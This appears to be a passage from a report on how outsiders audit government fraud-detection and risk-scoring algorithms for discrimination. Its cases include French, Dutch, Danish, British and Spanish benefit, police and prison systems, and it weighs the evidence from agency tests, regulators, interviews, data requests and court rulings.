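The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, later looked into whether the model disadvantaged them. It closed the case after a site visit and a briefing on classified material, as it reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The IMA was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and it also drew on the department's own fairness assessment.

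But a model can disadvantage foreign nationals through proxies, and the department's table showed that this one referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The table does not separate EU citizens from other foreign nationals, so the authority may have seen better evidence about EU citizens. Outsiders cannot check, because the evidence is classified.

### What the French agency told its ethics committee

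In October 2025 the CNAF's statistics department compared the highest-scoring households with all the households the agency pays. *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, lawyer for the groups challenging the scoring, quotes the department's figures. Those below are for the older model, which the agency used until the end of 2025.

| Household | Share of all recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks triggered by a score in 2024 |
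|---|---|---|---|
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| On minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Receiving an allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

Single fathers made up about 1 percent of recipients and 4 percent of the top scores, so they were at least about as over-represented as single mothers. The model therefore seems to give higher scores to single parents of either sex, but most of those affected are women because most single parents are women.

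On 4 November 2025 a working group of the CNAF's ethics committee discussed single parents. The group included outside experts, board members, agency staff and a representative of users' associations. The minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (CNAF, 2025), report that single-parent families made up 49 percent of the top 1 percent of scores under the older model, but accounted for 27 percent of the long and large overpayments that the model is meant to find. Long overpayments occurred in 31 percent of their files, compared with 18 percent of all files.

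These figures are consistent. If single parents are 16 percent of recipients and have 31/18 times the average risk, they should account for about 27 percent of overpayments. The dispute is whether that risk justifies their share of the highest scores.

### Over-targeting or higher risk

Critics can point out that single parents account for about a quarter of the overpayments but nearly half of the highest scores. Single parents would face far fewer checks if each group's share of checks matched its share of overpayments.

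A defender of the model can reply that it is meant to find the riskiest files, not a cross-section of all files with overpayments. As with the Swedish model, a group with a higher average risk can dominate the top of the ranking. The example below applies the French shares to 10,000 households, rounds 49 percent to half, and assumes that 60 percent of the top-scoring households in each group have an overpayment.

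| | Single parents | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,600 | 8,400 |
| With a long overpayment | 496 | 1,304 |
| In the top 1% of scores | 50 | 50 |
| Correctly selected | 30 | 30 |
| Wrongly selected | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.3% |

In this example, a high score is equally reliable for both groups, so the CNAF's figures are compatible with a model that ranks everyone by real risk. But a single parent with no overpayment is still about six times as likely to be selected as anyone else with no overpayment. If the true precision were lower for single parents, the model would also overestimate their risk. The minutes do not give precision for each group, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

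The overpayments include honest mistakes, but the working group worried that publishing the figures could revive old suspicions that single parents hide work or a partner. It still recommended explaining the model and its effects widely.

The group also noted that single parents' share of checks would fall if the agency checked more people. Single parents would make up about half of the checks if inspectors took the top 1 percent of scores (138,000 households), and 40 to 43 percent if they took the top 5 percent (690,000). Even so, the number of single-parent households under investigation would rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

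### The agency disputes its own study

The CNAF had sent the October study to the ethics committee without marking it confidential, according to La Quadrature du Net. Some of the groups suing the agency have seats on the committee, and the claimants submitted the study to the court in December 2025. In a filing of 20 January 2026, the CNAF objected that its own study was not reliable or significant.

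La Quadrature du Net and its allies replied that the study covered every recipient in 2024, so the results could not be an accident of sampling. This is a good answer to the claim that the figures are not significant. The study also found that single parents' share was higher among the checks that scores had actually triggered than in the top 5 percent. That finding addresses a more serious possible objection, that the top 5 percent includes many households inspectors never check. The agency had also used the same 43 percent figure with its working group, whose minutes are on the agency's website.

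The study is weaker evidence about the model that replaced the older one in January 2026. The new model has one part for months before income declarations were filled in automatically and another for later months. The CNAF calculated that single parents would make up 43 percent of the top 5 percent under the first part and 40 percent under the second. The working group warned that inspectors might use the new scores differently, and asked for figures from live use.

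### How far to trust an agency's own tests

An agency's admission of a disparity is usually more credible than its assurance that a model is fair, because the admission goes against the agency's interests. The DWP found that its model referred older people more often and less accurately, a result it had strong reasons to avoid. Its conclusion that discrimination was a minimal concern deserves less weight, because it rests on a definition of success that the department chose. The same caution applies to AI developers' reports on the safety of their own models.

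Some of an agency's choices are hard to challenge even from inside. The CNAF's model looks for overpayments of at least €600, and the working group could not learn whether a threshold of €1,000 would change who gets high scores, because that would have required building a second model. The minutes describe this as disproportionate work. The group also asked the CNAF to analyze nationality and disability the way it had analyzed single parents. The October study had counted some of these households among the high scores, but a count alone cannot show whether the model over-targets them or they are at higher risk.

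Outsiders also depend on the agency to keep testing and publishing. In October 2026 a minister declined to give an MP referral rates by protected characteristic, and did not mention the age ratios the department had already published for the advances model.

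## Investigations by equality bodies and regulators with legal powers

Journalists can ask an agency for evidence and sue if it refuses, but some public bodies can order the agency to answer. A data protection authority can demand files, enter offices, question officials and inspect computer systems. Sweden's benefits agency withdrew its model within weeks of receiving questions from such an authority. Some equality bodies can demand records when people complain of discrimination. A national statistics office has records of where people and their parents were born, and can link these to an agency's lists without revealing anyone's origin to the agency.

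Two Dutch bodies used their legal powers to investigate the childcare benefits affair. The benefits department of the Dutch tax administration had punished parents harshly for small mistakes, often by reclaiming large sums. A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" but did not determine whether it had affected all parents equally.

### How the benefits department used nationality

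The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) began the first investigation after a tip in April 2017. According to its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an informant alleged that the tax administration's benefits department recorded Dutch applicants' second nationalities and used nationality to choose whom to check. The tax administration denied both in a letter that July. The department's director corrected the denial only in April 2019, the month investigators first visited. The authority made four written demands for information and documents, visited twice, and took statements from the director and from current and former staff.

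Since 2013 the department had used a risk model with several dozen indicators. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand without knowing what had raised their scores, and these checks could delay payments.

The authority obtained eight scorecards listing the indicators and their points. The card for May 2018 gave 8 points to applicants with Dutch nationality, or with none recorded, and -1 to everyone else. The director testified that lacking Dutch nationality raised the estimated risk, so the points apparently counted in an applicant's favour. Someone who had obtained only the card, through a freedom-of-information request, could have concluded that Dutch applicants were the greater risk.

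The department dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. The department had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the authority could confirm the indicator's use only from that date, although the tax administration itself dated its use to 2013.

Staff also searched by nationality outside the model. On a form from July 2013, they ordered a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities to reveal sudden increases within one group. In two fraud investigations, staff requested data on all applicants with Ghanaian or Bulgarian nationality. The authority could not establish whether the searches had taken place every month or what staff had done with the results. An employee had deleted the queries, citing European data protection law.

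In July 2020 the authority concluded that the indicator and the searches discriminated by nationality. Nationality can matter for this benefit, because foreign applicants must be living in the Netherlands legally. But the department could have used an indicator that combined nationality with residence status. Its indicator treated a foreigner who was entitled to the benefit as a higher risk than a Dutch citizen. The authority did not find racial discrimination, because it could not show that the department had intended or could have foreseen a distinction by ethnic origin. It also did not measure how much more often the department had checked foreign parents.

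### Counting which parents the department checked

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, made that measurement after several dozen parents complained of discrimination. It demanded records on everyone who had received childcare benefit in 2014, the year at the centre of earlier inquiries, and in 2018, for comparison. Its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) covers 527,838 recipients in 2014 and 664,036 in 2018.

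The tax administration had nationality data, so the institute did not need a statistics office. It counted recipients as of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989. Everyone else counted as Dutch, including Dutch-born children of immigrants who had only Dutch nationality. If the department also checked these children of immigrants more often, the figures understate the gap.

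The institute compared the groups with odds ratios, dividing the odds of selection for recipients of foreign origin by the odds for recipients of Dutch origin.

| | Dutch origin, 2014 | Foreign origin, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the checks studied | 11.03% | 21.38% | 2.19 | 1.33 |
| Selected by the risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selected for a high benefit amount | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 3.52 |
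| Investigated by the organised fraud team | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | Team abolished |
| Labelled "intent or gross negligence" | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| On the tax administration's fraud register | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The institute describes these ratios as how many times more often something happened to people of foreign origin. That description is nearly right for rare events but overstates the difference in the first row, where 21.38 percent is 1.94 times 11.03 percent. Most checks were letters or desk reviews before the department set the final amount, and the gap for those checks was much smaller than for the risk model or the fraud team.

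Removing the nationality indicator could not have closed all of the model's large gap in the table. The model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they had. Yet in 2014 it selected 1.43 percent of people with Dutch and another nationality, compared with 0.43 percent of other recipients, so other indicators must have raised dual nationals' scores.

The gap persisted when the institute compared parents of the same sex, with similar numbers of children or with the same type of childcare. The institute did not compare parents with the same income. Childcare benefit depends on income, so differences in income could explain part of the gap in checks on high amounts.

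The study also lacks data on which applications contained errors, so it tests statistical parity but not false positive rates. Some separate evidence of error exists for the label "intent or gross negligence", which the department applied automatically to parents whose debt exceeded a set amount. It then refused these parents a repayment plan based on what they could afford. A later sample suggested that about 94 percent of these labels were unjustified. If that share was similar in both groups, wrong accusations made up most of the gap in labels. The size of the gap is less certain, because officials recorded the label in free text and the institute had to find it by word search.

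Under EU equality law, a considerable statistical difference, or a smaller one that persists, can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. Because of these gaps, the institute applied that presumption to every complaint, so parents did not have to prove why the department had picked them. Instead, the tax administration had to show that the difference had nothing to do with origin or that its practice was justified. Unlike the data protection authority, the institute treated a difference by foreign origin as a difference by race, and it did not require intent.

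### Linking student records to origin

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays students who live away from their parents about €200 a month more than those who live at home. It used a risk profile to choose whose living arrangements to check. When journalists reported in 2023 that DUO mostly accused students with a migration background, a spokesman said, "We don't know what a student's background is" (DutchNews.nl, 2023). DUO had not officially evaluated its fraud checks since 2012.

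The consultancy PwC then investigated for the government and found indirect discrimination. But it had no hard data on origin, so researchers had to rely on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing data on students' origin at each stage of DUO's process. In May 2024 it gave DUO and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, totals rounded to the nearest ten, and only for groups of more than ten people. Algorithm Audit had no legal power to demand the totals, so it depended on DUO's cooperation. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses totals for more than 300,000 students from five years between 2014 and 2022. Its main results cover the 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014.

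The profile gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Students on lower vocational courses and those living near their parents scored higher, and students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in both groups. The profile rated students with a non-European migration background high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

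DUO staff then reviewed the list by hand, which widened the gap. They selected students with a non-European background for home visits 6.2 times as often overall, and 5.5 times as often among those with a high-risk rating. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials but did not investigate the cause. The work instructions are a plausible cause. They told staff to skip student houses, and staff also considered whether a student was registered with relatives. Students who live with a brother or aunt are entitled to the higher grant, and a lawyer for several accused students told DutchNews.nl that students from ethnic minorities were more likely to live with such relatives.

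Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse. That is about half the disparity in selection, which suggests that visits to these students led to a finding of misuse more often. They may have broken the rules more often, or inspectors may have been quicker to conclude that they had. The findings were not always reliable. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won a quarter of the court cases over reclaimed grants. DUO had also checked some students at random, but Algorithm Audit considered that sample too small to show whether misuse differed by origin.

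The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had stopped DUO from using the profile in 2023 and told it to check students at random. The government apologised in March 2024 after PwC's report, before the statistics office's data arrived. The data protection authority later found that DUO had broken data protection law by distinguishing between students without objective justification. DUO had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service.

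Auditors who cannot get data on students' origin can partly make up for it with a tool built by Holstege and colleagues, which searches for groups of similar students whom a process treats differently. In DUO's data, the tool found groups that matched the known disparities. But an auditor would still need data on origin to know that a group defined by education and distance consisted largely of students with a non-European background.

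### The French ombudsman's report

France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, examined several agencies in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (April 2026). Its staff studied complaints, questioned the national agencies, and interviewed sociologists, campaign groups and people living in poverty. They also visited six local or regional offices to see how officials carried out checks, then discussed their findings with the national agencies in hearings. The report's analysis of discrimination leaves out the CNAF's model, on which the ombudsman had given an opinion in a pending court case.

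Combining these sources exposed gaps in the official accounts. The ombudsman was told that CNAF investigators did not know what risk had led to a check, but complaints showed that investigators had named it in their reports. The visits also showed that local managers used their own criteria to choose households from the model's list for in-person checks. They did not report these choices to the CNAF, so its national figures cannot show how managers' judgment affects different groups.

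The report distinguishes over-targeting, when an algorithm gives a group higher scores, from over-checking, when those scores lead to more checks. The pension agency's tool uses sex, age, address and family situation. Since 2025, local pension offices have had to check every file the national agency sends them, so any over-targeting by the tool would lead directly to over-checking.

French law allows some differences in treatment if they are a necessary and appropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The ombudsman found that agencies had not shown this. Some presented their tools as a way to fight fraud, but the tools look for overpayments, and no automated system can detect intent. The farm workers' agency had excluded nationality to avoid discrimination but did not justify keeping sex, age and region of birth.

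The agencies had also barely evaluated the effects on different groups. The health insurance agency ruled out discrimination without an analysis, and the pension agency could not provide one either. Data protection impact assessments were unfinished or late, or did not address discrimination. Yet the checks can be very intrusive. To check recipients of subsidised health cover, the health insurance agency obtains 12 months of bank statements for everyone in the household, and it finds anomalies in only about 8 percent of cases.

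The ombudsman therefore established a risk of discrimination, but not its extent. Investigators can't obtain an analysis that an agency never made. The Dutch institute avoided this problem by demanding individual records and doing the analysis itself. The French report recommends that agencies keep some random checks, compare flag rates and false positive rates between groups, and publish their analyses. Agencies don't have to comply, and the report repeats a recommendation on unannounced home visits that the ombudsman first made in 2017.

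### Delay and dependence on the agency

The Dutch investigations came too late for many of the people affected. The benefits department had removed the nationality indicator six months before the data protection authority's first visit. The institute published its findings on 2014 eight years later. The tax administration switched off another tax risk model in May 2018, but *Effecten RAM-spreadsheets met een selectie op nationaliteit en postcode* (2026), a report on the effects of selecting people by nationality and postcode, came out in January 2026.

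Investigators with legal powers still had to rely on the agency. The authority received a false denial and could not recover the deleted queries. The institute needed months of talks to learn what data existed, and then analysed the data at the tax administration's premises, on the administration's laptops. It requested a second set of records in autumn 2021 and received them in late February 2022. The tax administration checked the institute's code for errors but did not see its interpretation before publication.

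The institute also needed people who could analyse the records of more than half a million recipients, and it had outside statisticians review the work. An equality body without such staff could obtain the same files and still be unable to tell whether the department had treated parents equally.

### Article 77 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also request any documentation the Act requires for a high-risk AI system if they need it to do their work. If the documents don't settle whether someone has violated fundamental rights law, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test. Testing could add a great deal, because neither of the Dutch childcare investigations ran the department's model to see how changing the nationality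 affected a score.

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency could argue that a model that only selects cases for review does none of these things.

The power will be of little use at first, because agencies and suppliers do not yet have to produce most of the documents an equality body would want. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The 2024 text also gives systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply. The European Commission's draft of the amendment routed requests through the market surveillance authority, which would add a step.

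Article 77 may also leave out many of the tools agencies use. The Défenseur des droits counts an algorithm as an AI system only if it learns from data, and found that most algorithms in French benefit agencies follow rules written entirely by people. DUO's profile, which awarded points for three criteria, would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason.

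## Interviews, personal data requests and reconstruction: Denmark and Spain

If an agency withholds its model and records, and no authority with legal powers steps in, outsiders can still interview the people the model scores and the staff who use the scores. Amnesty International relied heavily on such interviews in Denmark, and Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, did the same in two audits in Spain. Both organisations also used whatever documents or public statistics they could get.

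### Amnesty's study of the Danish benefits agency

Udbetaling Danmark pays pensions, child benefits and other support to about 2.4 million people. By 2019 it was using up to 60 algorithms for fraud detection and other purposes, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024).

From May 2022 to April 2023, Amnesty reviewed laws, earlier research and documents that Lighthouse Reports had obtained. From September 2023 to January 2024, it held 34 interviews and two focus groups. It also sent freedom-of-information requests to seven public bodies and received the last answers in April 2024.

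Nine of the interviews were with officials, including the agency's data scientists. Only six were with individual benefit recipients, all women with a refugee background whom Amnesty found through a community organisation. Another 12 people, all with disabilities, took part in the focus groups. The other interviewees included academics, community leaders and a member of parliament.

Amnesty struggled to find people who would talk about being investigated, because many feared a backlash from the authorities. Danish law does not require authorities to tell people that an algorithm selected them, so someone under investigation may not know whether a model, a neighbour's tip or a police report prompted it.

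The agency released redacted documents on four models.

| Model | What it looks for | What Amnesty could read |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious employment | Maternity benefit claims based on sham jobs | Inputs such as salary and whether relatives own the company; training on about 30 known fraud cases |
| Unusual sickness absence | Odd patterns of sick leave | The general method, but too little to list the inputs |
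| Really Single | People who receive a supplement for single people but may have a partner | Inputs such as income, floor area and number of rooms, and a chart of their importance |
| Model Abroad | People who may have left Denmark without saying so | Inputs such as citizenship, bank accounts, property and border crossings |

These documents showed that the first model relied on about 30 fraud cases, all from 2016, which are a poor basis for judging every later claim. But the agency had blacked out the weights and many of the inputs, so Amnesty could not calculate anyone's score.

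In January 2024 Amnesty proposed a joint audit. The agency refused, arguing that the data were sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. In March Amnesty requested risk ratings and demographic data to test whether the models treated groups differently. The agency replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases.

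The first reason is only partly convincing, because the agency feeds citizenship into Model Abroad and could at least have compared Danes with foreigners. The second reason is a problem even for an auditor with full access, because nobody can calculate past flag rates from lists that no longer exist. Amnesty suggested that the agency keep totals for each group, which would allow such tests without storing individual histories.

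### What Amnesty concluded and how the agency replied

Amnesty concluded that Really Single risks discriminating indirectly against migrants, disabled people and others with unusual households. The model identifies statistical outliers, and officials told Amnesty that 20 adults registered in a two-room flat would be suspicious. Amnesty cites research by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter, who found that 3 percent of older people in Denmark's majority population live in extended families, compared with 41 percent of older people from Pakistan. A widow who lives with her son's family could therefore count as an outlier even if she is single.

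The model could plausibly discriminate in this way, but that does not show how often it does. By Amnesty's own account, the model may also flag people who live alone in large homes, and they may more often be ethnic Danes. Without flag rates, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

The one result the agency provided was that 54 percent of the Really Single cases its control unit opened in 2023 were legitimate. Amnesty responded that the agency must ensure false positives do not occur, but no screening model can achieve that. The other 46 percent of cases did contain a problem. To judge that rate, readers would need to know how often random checks of single claimants would find a problem, and the agency gave neither that baseline nor a breakdown by group.

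Amnesty's finding on Model Abroad is firmer because it rests on the model's design. The model uses citizenship as an input, and the agency gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Amnesty calls this direct discrimination. The agency replied that citizenship alone counts only as a weak tie, and that the model flags people only if they also have weak or no ties to Denmark. Amnesty answered that using citizenship as an input is discriminatory whatever its weight.

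Amnesty also suggested checking tax residence as a less intrusive alternative. That would probably miss some of the people the agency is looking for, since someone who leaves the country without telling the authorities may still be recorded as a resident.

The agency rejected the wider finding that discrimination is built into its models and said a caseworker reviews every case. It also disputed Amnesty's argument that the models amount to "social scoring", which the EU's AI Act bans.

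### What the interviews added

Officials admitted in interviews that the housing register, which supplies data for Really Single, contains many mistakes because owners do not always report changes. This information was not in the documents. The admission is strong evidence because the officials had no reason to invent a flaw in their own data. According to the agency's guidelines for caseworkers, which Amnesty obtained separately, there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting.

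Recipients described how this vagueness affects them. One man in a focus group had been married for 46 years when his wife moved to a nursing home because of her disability. The municipality wrote that the couple should now count as separated, and he had to sign a letter confirming that they were still married. An official at an organisation for older people said that pensioners receive letters asking how often they eat with a friend, and that they find it hard to prove they live alone.

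But these accounts do not show that an algorithm caused the trouble. The husband's letter came from a municipality, and nothing in his account connects it to Really Single. A former official described a similar dispute from before the agency existed, over a divorced couple who lived on different floors of one building and shared a car. Copenhagen's fraud investigators also told Amnesty that they themselves treat large households as a warning sign. If the agency switched off the model, its staff might still suspect many of the same people.

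### VioGén: interviews with women who reported violence

VioGén is a Spanish police system that estimates a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. When she reports him, an officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, and the system rates her risk at one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The rating, which officers can raise but not lower, determines how much police protection she gets.

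Eticas first approached Spain's interior ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress intervened. Eticas offered a free, confidential audit from the inside. Officials welcomed the idea but did not act on it. In 2021 Eticas began an outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of survivors, and published it as *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022).

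An interviewer spoke by phone to 31 women from the foundation's network who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. Seven lawyers answered an online questionnaire, and Eticas interviewed two representatives of the foundation. Over 80 percent of the women reported problems with the police questionnaire, and 35 percent said nobody had told them their risk level. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' web summary, reverses the second figure, giving 35 percent as the share who knew their score.

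The women's accounts show how wrong information can enter the form. Many answered the questions in shock, straight after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Officers in one city told a migrant woman to go back to her country and refused her complaint. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. An auditor with the full formula would have missed these problems, because a correct formula still gives a wrong score if the officer ticks the wrong box, and gives no score if the officer never opens the form.

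Eticas acknowledged that its sample was not representative but wrote that these problems led to poor or biased inputs in 80 percent of cases. The interviews cannot support that claim, because the women all belonged to one support network and a woman who finds a question confusing may still answer it correctly.

Interviews can also reach people a system never scores. Of 473 women killed by partners or former partners in the regions and years Eticas studied, 347 had never reported the man to the police. Interviewees mentioned fear of deportation and of leaving children alone with a violent father. In Denmark, caseworkers at 7 of the 25 women's shelters that answered Amnesty's survey said residents lacked the technology they needed to apply for benefits.

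### Homicide records as a substitute for risk scores

Eticas also wanted to know whether VioGén worked equally well for different women. The ministry had refused access to its data, so Eticas used the judiciary's public records of women killed between 2009 and 2019. In 126 cases, the woman had previously reported the man who killed her. Eticas counted the 55 women who had received a protection order as recognised by the system and the other 71 as missed.

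Among the women whose records showed whether they had children, 48 of 100 mothers had received protection, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. Eticas concluded that women without children had "systematically" received lower risk scores. This goes well beyond the data, because the records contained no VioGén scores and, as Eticas noted, judges decide on protection orders. A judge may be more willing to issue one when children are involved. The groups are also small, so the gap of 19 percentage points, which has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, could be due to chance.

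Looking only at women who died also underestimates the share of women in danger whom the system identified, and the error grows as protection becomes more effective. Suppose 100 women would be killed without protection, and the system identifies 60 of them, who are then protected. If protection prevents half of those 60 deaths, 30 protected and 40 unprotected women die. Someone who sees only the deaths would conclude that the system had identified 30 of 70 women in danger, or 43 percent, when it had identified 60 percent.

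VioGén's developers reported that a newer scale for homicide risk identifies 84 percent of cases that end in homicide. The police introduced it only in March 2019, so Eticas's records contain little information about it. But people connected to the ministry or the police had carried out most of the published evaluations, so Eticas was right to ask for an independent one.

### RisCanvi: two audits of the same prison tool

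Since 2009, Catalonia has used RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter 43 risk factors, and judges see the result when they decide on parole. Eticas audited RisCanvi with the human rights group Irídia for *Automating (In)Justice*, interviewing prisoners, lawyers, psychologists and other staff. It also compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on 3,600 people released in 2015 (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*).

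Eticas found that prisoners did not know about RisCanvi, that many staff did not trust it and had not been trained in how it worked, and that its links between risk factors and risk levels looked arbitrary. It concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who designed RisCanvi, told Desmarais that it reduces mistaken releases and had changed substantially since 2015. From 2016 it distinguished between types of reoffending, which he believes reduced false alarms. His objection weakens the statistical findings, but not what prisoners and staff said about their own experience.

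The company Dribia Data Research had meanwhile audited RisCanvi with the justice department's records from 2015 to 2020. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) examined five risks, including violent reoffending and self-harm. According to Desmarais, Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, though the tool underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. Interviews could not have shown this, because no prisoner or psychologist sees enough cases to compare error rates between groups. Dribia still recommended replacing the tool or at least evaluating the current models.

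The evidence on staff attitudes also conflicts. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza reports that prison officials think well of RisCanvi, and that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. An official told AlgorithmWatch that about 750 people work with it every day (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). An auditor could easily find both admirers and critics among that many users, but would need a random sample to learn which group is larger.

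### Whether staff defer to the score

Eticas treats both Spanish tools as automated in practice because staff rarely change the result. Police kept VioGén's rating in 95 percent of cases, according to a 2014 study, and prison staff change fewer than 5 percent of RisCanvi's results. The interior ministry regards VioGén as a source of recommendations. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports criticism that some officers follow the software blindly, but describes the system's performance as reasonable.

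Staff who rarely change a score may be accepting whatever the computer produces, or they may have looked at the case and agreed. Interviews can help auditors tell which, since an officer might admit to never questioning a score, but Eticas interviewed no police officers for its VioGén audit. A better test would be to have staff record their own judgment before seeing the score, so that auditors could count how often they changed their minds, and in which direction. If Castillo Ocaranza is right that RisCanvi is more lenient than prison staff, deferring to it may help some prisoners get parole.

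### Asking for one's own score

Under data protection law, a person can make a subject access request for the data an organisation holds on them. Lighthouse Reports found that French benefit recipients could obtain their own risk scores only this way. Such a request can give an interviewee hard evidence of what the model did in their case, which the Danish interviewees lacked.

The French investigation shows why access to a person's own file matters. Juliette, a single mother, was investigated after receiving gifts from her family so she could visit her dying father, and she had to repay thousands of euros. When she typed her details into the journalists' reconstruction of the algorithm, she saw her score rise. But the journalists could not fully read the model in use at the time, so her real score may have been different, and her own file could have shown what it was.

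Requests become more useful when many people pool the answers. They can compare the recorded facts with their real lives and find recurring errors. They may even be able to reconstruct a secret formula. Rearranged, the logistic regression formula for a score $S$ reads

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Each volunteer supplies one such equation, in which only the weights $w$ are unknown. A model with 33 variables, each with three categories, has 67 unknowns, so data from 67 people with sufficiently varied files could in principle be enough to recover all the weights. Data from further volunteers could check the result. This method might recover the weights of the French model used until the end of 2025, if it is a logistic regression like the versions before and after it. The agency would have to supply exact scores and the data it used to calculate them. A model built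 from hundreds of decision trees would require far more people.

Volunteers don't need to be typical for an auditor to reconstruct the formula, which is the same for everyone, but they do if the auditor wants to know how often the model flags different groups. Suppose the model flags 10 percent of people in each of two groups, but a helpline for people under investigation recruits the volunteers from group B. The sample could then make it look as if the model flags group B more often.

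| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, volunteers | 5 | 25 |
| People not flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, volunteers | 45 | 45 |
| Flagged share of volunteers | 10% | 36% |

In this pool, the model would appear to flag group B 3.6 times as often, even though it treats the groups equally. Weighting the volunteers by age or income would not correct this, because the distortion comes from who had a reason to ask. Researchers who study conversations donated by users of AI systems have the same problem.

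A survey organisation could reduce the distortion by choosing benefit recipients at random and helping each one file a request, though some would decline. Requests also work only if the agency has kept the scores. The Danish agency overwrites its records of high-risk cases, so people who ask after an investigation may find that their record is gone.

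## What court cases brought to light

An agency that turns down a journalist's request usually faces no consequences. In court, it can lose the case by keeping its system secret, because judges may rule against a system they cannot check. Judges may also order the agency to hand over records, or make it justify a disparity that outsiders have only partly documented. Agencies also have to defend their systems in written briefs, which claimants can publish and quote later.

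### SyRI: a ruling against a model the court never saw

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch agencies pool their records on residents and run a risk model on the combined data to find possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The law behind it allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. The agencies did not have to tell people that the model had flagged them. A group of civil rights organisations sued the state, and the trade union FNV joined them.

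The claimants in the SyRI case suspected that the system used self-learning methods to build profiles of residents. The state denied this and said that SyRI merely compared existing data. But it would not show the District Court of The Hague the model or its indicators, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the state's description.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state also had to show that the intrusion on private life was proportionate. The court held that the state could not show this because the law was too opaque and too hard to verify. The court also saw a risk of bias, because agencies had used SyRI only in "problem districts", where the model might come to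 link low income or a migrant background with fraud. It could not tell whether the state had dealt with this risk, but it did not find that such bias had occurred.

The claimants won without presenting a single flag rate, which a journalist would have needed for a story about discrimination. But the ruling revealed almost nothing about SyRI's effects. The model stayed secret, and nobody learned whom it had flagged most or how often it was wrong. The court also left agencies a way to keep future models secret by accepting that other legal safeguards might make up for the lack of insight into how a model works. The state did not appeal.

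### BOSCO: source code that an auditor can compare with the law

Spain's BOSCO program applies rules and gives no risk score. When someone applies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households, the electricity company enters the applicant's details and BOSCO checks them against the legal conditions. It reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked. It gives a reason only in the last case, so rejected applicants do not learn why they were rejected.

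This makes BOSCO's source code far more useful than a risk model's. If the law grants the discount to households with a low income *or* three children, and a programmer has typed "and" instead of "or", anyone who compares the code with the law can see the mistake and work out which households it excludes. No law prescribes the right coefficient for a recent divorce, so a reader of the French benefits model had nothing comparable to check it against. Still, BOSCO's code would not show how many people the program had wrongly rejected, or whether the government databases it consults contain errors.

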